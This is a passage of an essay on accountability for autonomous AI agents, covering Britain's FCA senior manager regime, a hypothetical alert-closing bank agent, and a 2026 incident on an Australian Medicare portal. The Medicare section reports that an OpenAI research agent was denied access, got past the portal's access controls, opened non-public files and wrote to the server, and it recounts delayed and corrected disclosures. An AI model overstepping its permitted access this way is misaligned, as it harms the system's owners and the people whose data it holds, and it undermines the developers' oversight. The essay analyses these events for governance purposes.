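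It is less clear what steps would be reasonable for an agent. Sheldon Mills led a review of AI for the FCA's board, published in July 2026 as *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026). He reports that no firm argued for changing the regime's accountability model, though many are considering how to keep complying as automation increases. He agrees that the regime still applies, but thinks firms and regulators have yet to settle how it should work in practice for more autonomous AI. His seven priority recommendations include monitoring the move to autonomous models and adapting the regulatory framework. The FCA's board and executives will decide whether to follow them.

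Mills warns that accountability becomes harder to trace as people move from operating AI to only observing it, especially where models change over time or firms depend on suppliers and outside agents. The firms' support for the regime is weak evidence that it will work for people who only observe, since firms may be quite happy with a familiar standard whose demands nobody has yet spelled out.

The regime also has limits that better guidance for managers would not remove. Even if every senior manager took reasonable steps, agents at different firms might react to one another and cause a harm that no single firm can see. Outside regulated firms, there may be no one with a duty to take those steps. Mills reports that about 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and that few realise the formal routes to redress will not apply.

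### A manager with a title and no power

Suppose the bank names its head of financial crime as the senior manager responsible for the agent that closes alerts. The board bought the agent against her advice, the supplier controls the model, and her budget doesn't cover checking closed alerts. A regulator then finds that the bank has missed a large money-laundering scheme.

If the regulator considers only what she could do in her position, it may decide that she took the few steps open to her and impose no penalty. If it penalises her anyway, she is a moral crumple zone. Neither result serves the purpose of the rule, which is to give people who can control a risk a personal reason to do so.

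The reasonable-steps rule works better if those steps include a senior manager telling the board that she cannot control the agent, asking for limits on it, and refusing responsibility for it if the board won't listen. The regulator could then use her written warning to identify the people who ignored it. The chief executive and the chair are also senior managers, so the rule applies to them too. An inspector could test whether her authority is real by asking for an example of a decision she made about the agent against the wishes of the business.

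A named manager therefore doesn't need to control each closure for the rule to serve its purpose, but she needs a real say in whether the agent runs, what it may do and how much checking the bank pays for, and the authority to stop it. If her post doesn't carry those powers, the bank should have named someone whose post does.

### The comparison with employees

Managers have long answered for work they did not watch. A head of financial crime with a hundred human investigators doesn't review most of the cases they close, but she is still expected to explain a case that was closed wrongly. This is the best reason to doubt that being answerable for work ever depended on controlling it from moment to moment.

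The comparison is less helpful when something goes wrong despite good supervision. If an investigator takes a bribe to close an alert, and no reasonable check would have revealed it, the manager has a good excuse and the investigator can be blamed. If an agent wrongly closes the same alert, the manager's excuse may be just as good, but nobody below her can be blamed. Similarly, an employer is generally liable for its staff only if an employee has committed a wrong. An agent can't commit a wrong in the legal sense, so a court would have to find another basis for liability.

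The FCA's conduct rules require a senior manager who delegates to take reasonable steps to choose "an appropriate person" and oversee how that person does the work. An agent is not a person, but it makes more sense to treat a manager who gives work to an agent as fully responsible for it, as if she had done it herself, than to read the rule as leaving agents out.

Employees can also object to what managers ask of them. An investigator whose manager asks her to close a favoured client's alerts may refuse, or report him. A bank can instruct an agent to raise concerns, but the manager who wants the alerts closed may be the one who writes the agent's instructions. Although the Financial Stability Board dropped its phrase "synthetic employees", comparing agents to employees still supports a manager's duty to answer for an agent. But the interviews, references and training that count as reasonable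 steps with staff won't be enough for agents.

### The Medicare portal

In 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI both developed and ran the agent, so there is no need to divide responsibility between two companies, as there is with a bank and its supplier.

The agent used an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and it ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement, reports that the agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. OpenAI expected it to use published statistics. On 18 June, the agent requested information from a Medicare statistics portal and was denied. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare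 web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". It opened non-public files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

The Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. They provide most of this timeline, as summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

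| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent opens non-public files on the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
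| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

The agent and OpenAI's decision to run it with internet access and reduced safeguards together caused the breach. Legal liability was uncertain. Many computer crimes require intent, and nobody seems to have intended this breach. In The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said a taskforce would examine what it means in law to gain unauthorised access "albeit in an unintended way".

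Blame is easier to assign for the delay than for the breach. Nobody at OpenAI chose to enter the portal, and people can reasonably disagree about how predictable the breach was. But for four weeks after the security team recorded the incident, people at the company knew about it and could have told the Australian government. Kwon said at the hearing that they had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff thought of it as "a technical situation" and looked for technical people to contact. These are excuses in the philosophical sense, meaning that they admit the failure but try to reduce the blame. Kwon did not press them very far and called the response "not good enough".

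In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its models entered government websites in ways they were not authorised to, and apologises. Nobody had directed the agent to do this, but OpenAI did not use that as an excuse. Baum and colleagues would also hold OpenAI answerable, since it had chosen the agent's task, access and safeguards.

Its answers were less reliable than they first seemed. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. The statement of 28 September, as IT-Online reproduces it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Marles had also told the public that the agent behaved like an ordinary visitor at three other government websites, but the same statement describes failed attempts to get past access controls in connection with one of them. Both corrections came from OpenAI, which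 held the records, and outsiders can rely on such answers only to the extent that they can check them against evidence.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email. A right to demand an explanation is of little use to people who don't know that anything happened. At the time of the hearing, the Australian government was considering a duty to report such incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one.

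The Australian government also had something to explain, though this doesn't reduce what OpenAI has to answer for. Services Australia ran an old portal and left a security warning unread for a day and a half, and news of it reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI's email.

Public questioning may have improved OpenAI's conduct. Kwon told the hearing that the company now notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident, and that it had warned the New South Wales government of another breach within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* adds that OpenAI was reviewing tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. New real-time monitoring also contributed to the faster warning, so public pressure does not fully explain it.

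A financial firm in Britain would have known in advance which senior manager was responsible for the area, and its regulators would have expected prompt notice. Australia had no equivalent for AI developers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) quotes Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, as saying there was "no federal oversight of AI models". OpenAI therefore decided when and to whom to report the incident, and whom to send to answer for it.

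### Answering without moment-to-moment control

People can still answer for what an agent does without controlling it moment to moment, as long as someone controls the conditions in which it works. Justifying an outcome means giving reasons for a choice. The bank's manager can defend or regret the limits she chose for the agent, even though she made no choice about the restaurant's alert. If the bank could no longer change, restrict or withdraw the agent, the only choice left to justify would be the decision to deploy it, and the people who made that decision may have left the bank.

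Within those limits, the duty to answer is worth having. It brings out information that only the bank holds, and one answer can lead the bank to correct many decisions. If the manager has to explain the restaurant's alert properly, she should search for other closures based on the same festival, and may find eleven more.

People who expect to answer for a decision may also prepare better. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability in 1999 and found that it improved people's thinking mainly when they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their decision-making to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. People who learned this only after committing themselves tended to defend what they had done. The experiments did not involve people who supervise AI agents, but they suggest that the bank should tell its manager before deployment what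 she will have to explain, and that an inspector should ask about her precautions as well as the result.

A manager with no power over the agent could still explain the restaurant's closure to the inspector. That would have some value for the victims, but the agent would close the next similar alert in the same way.
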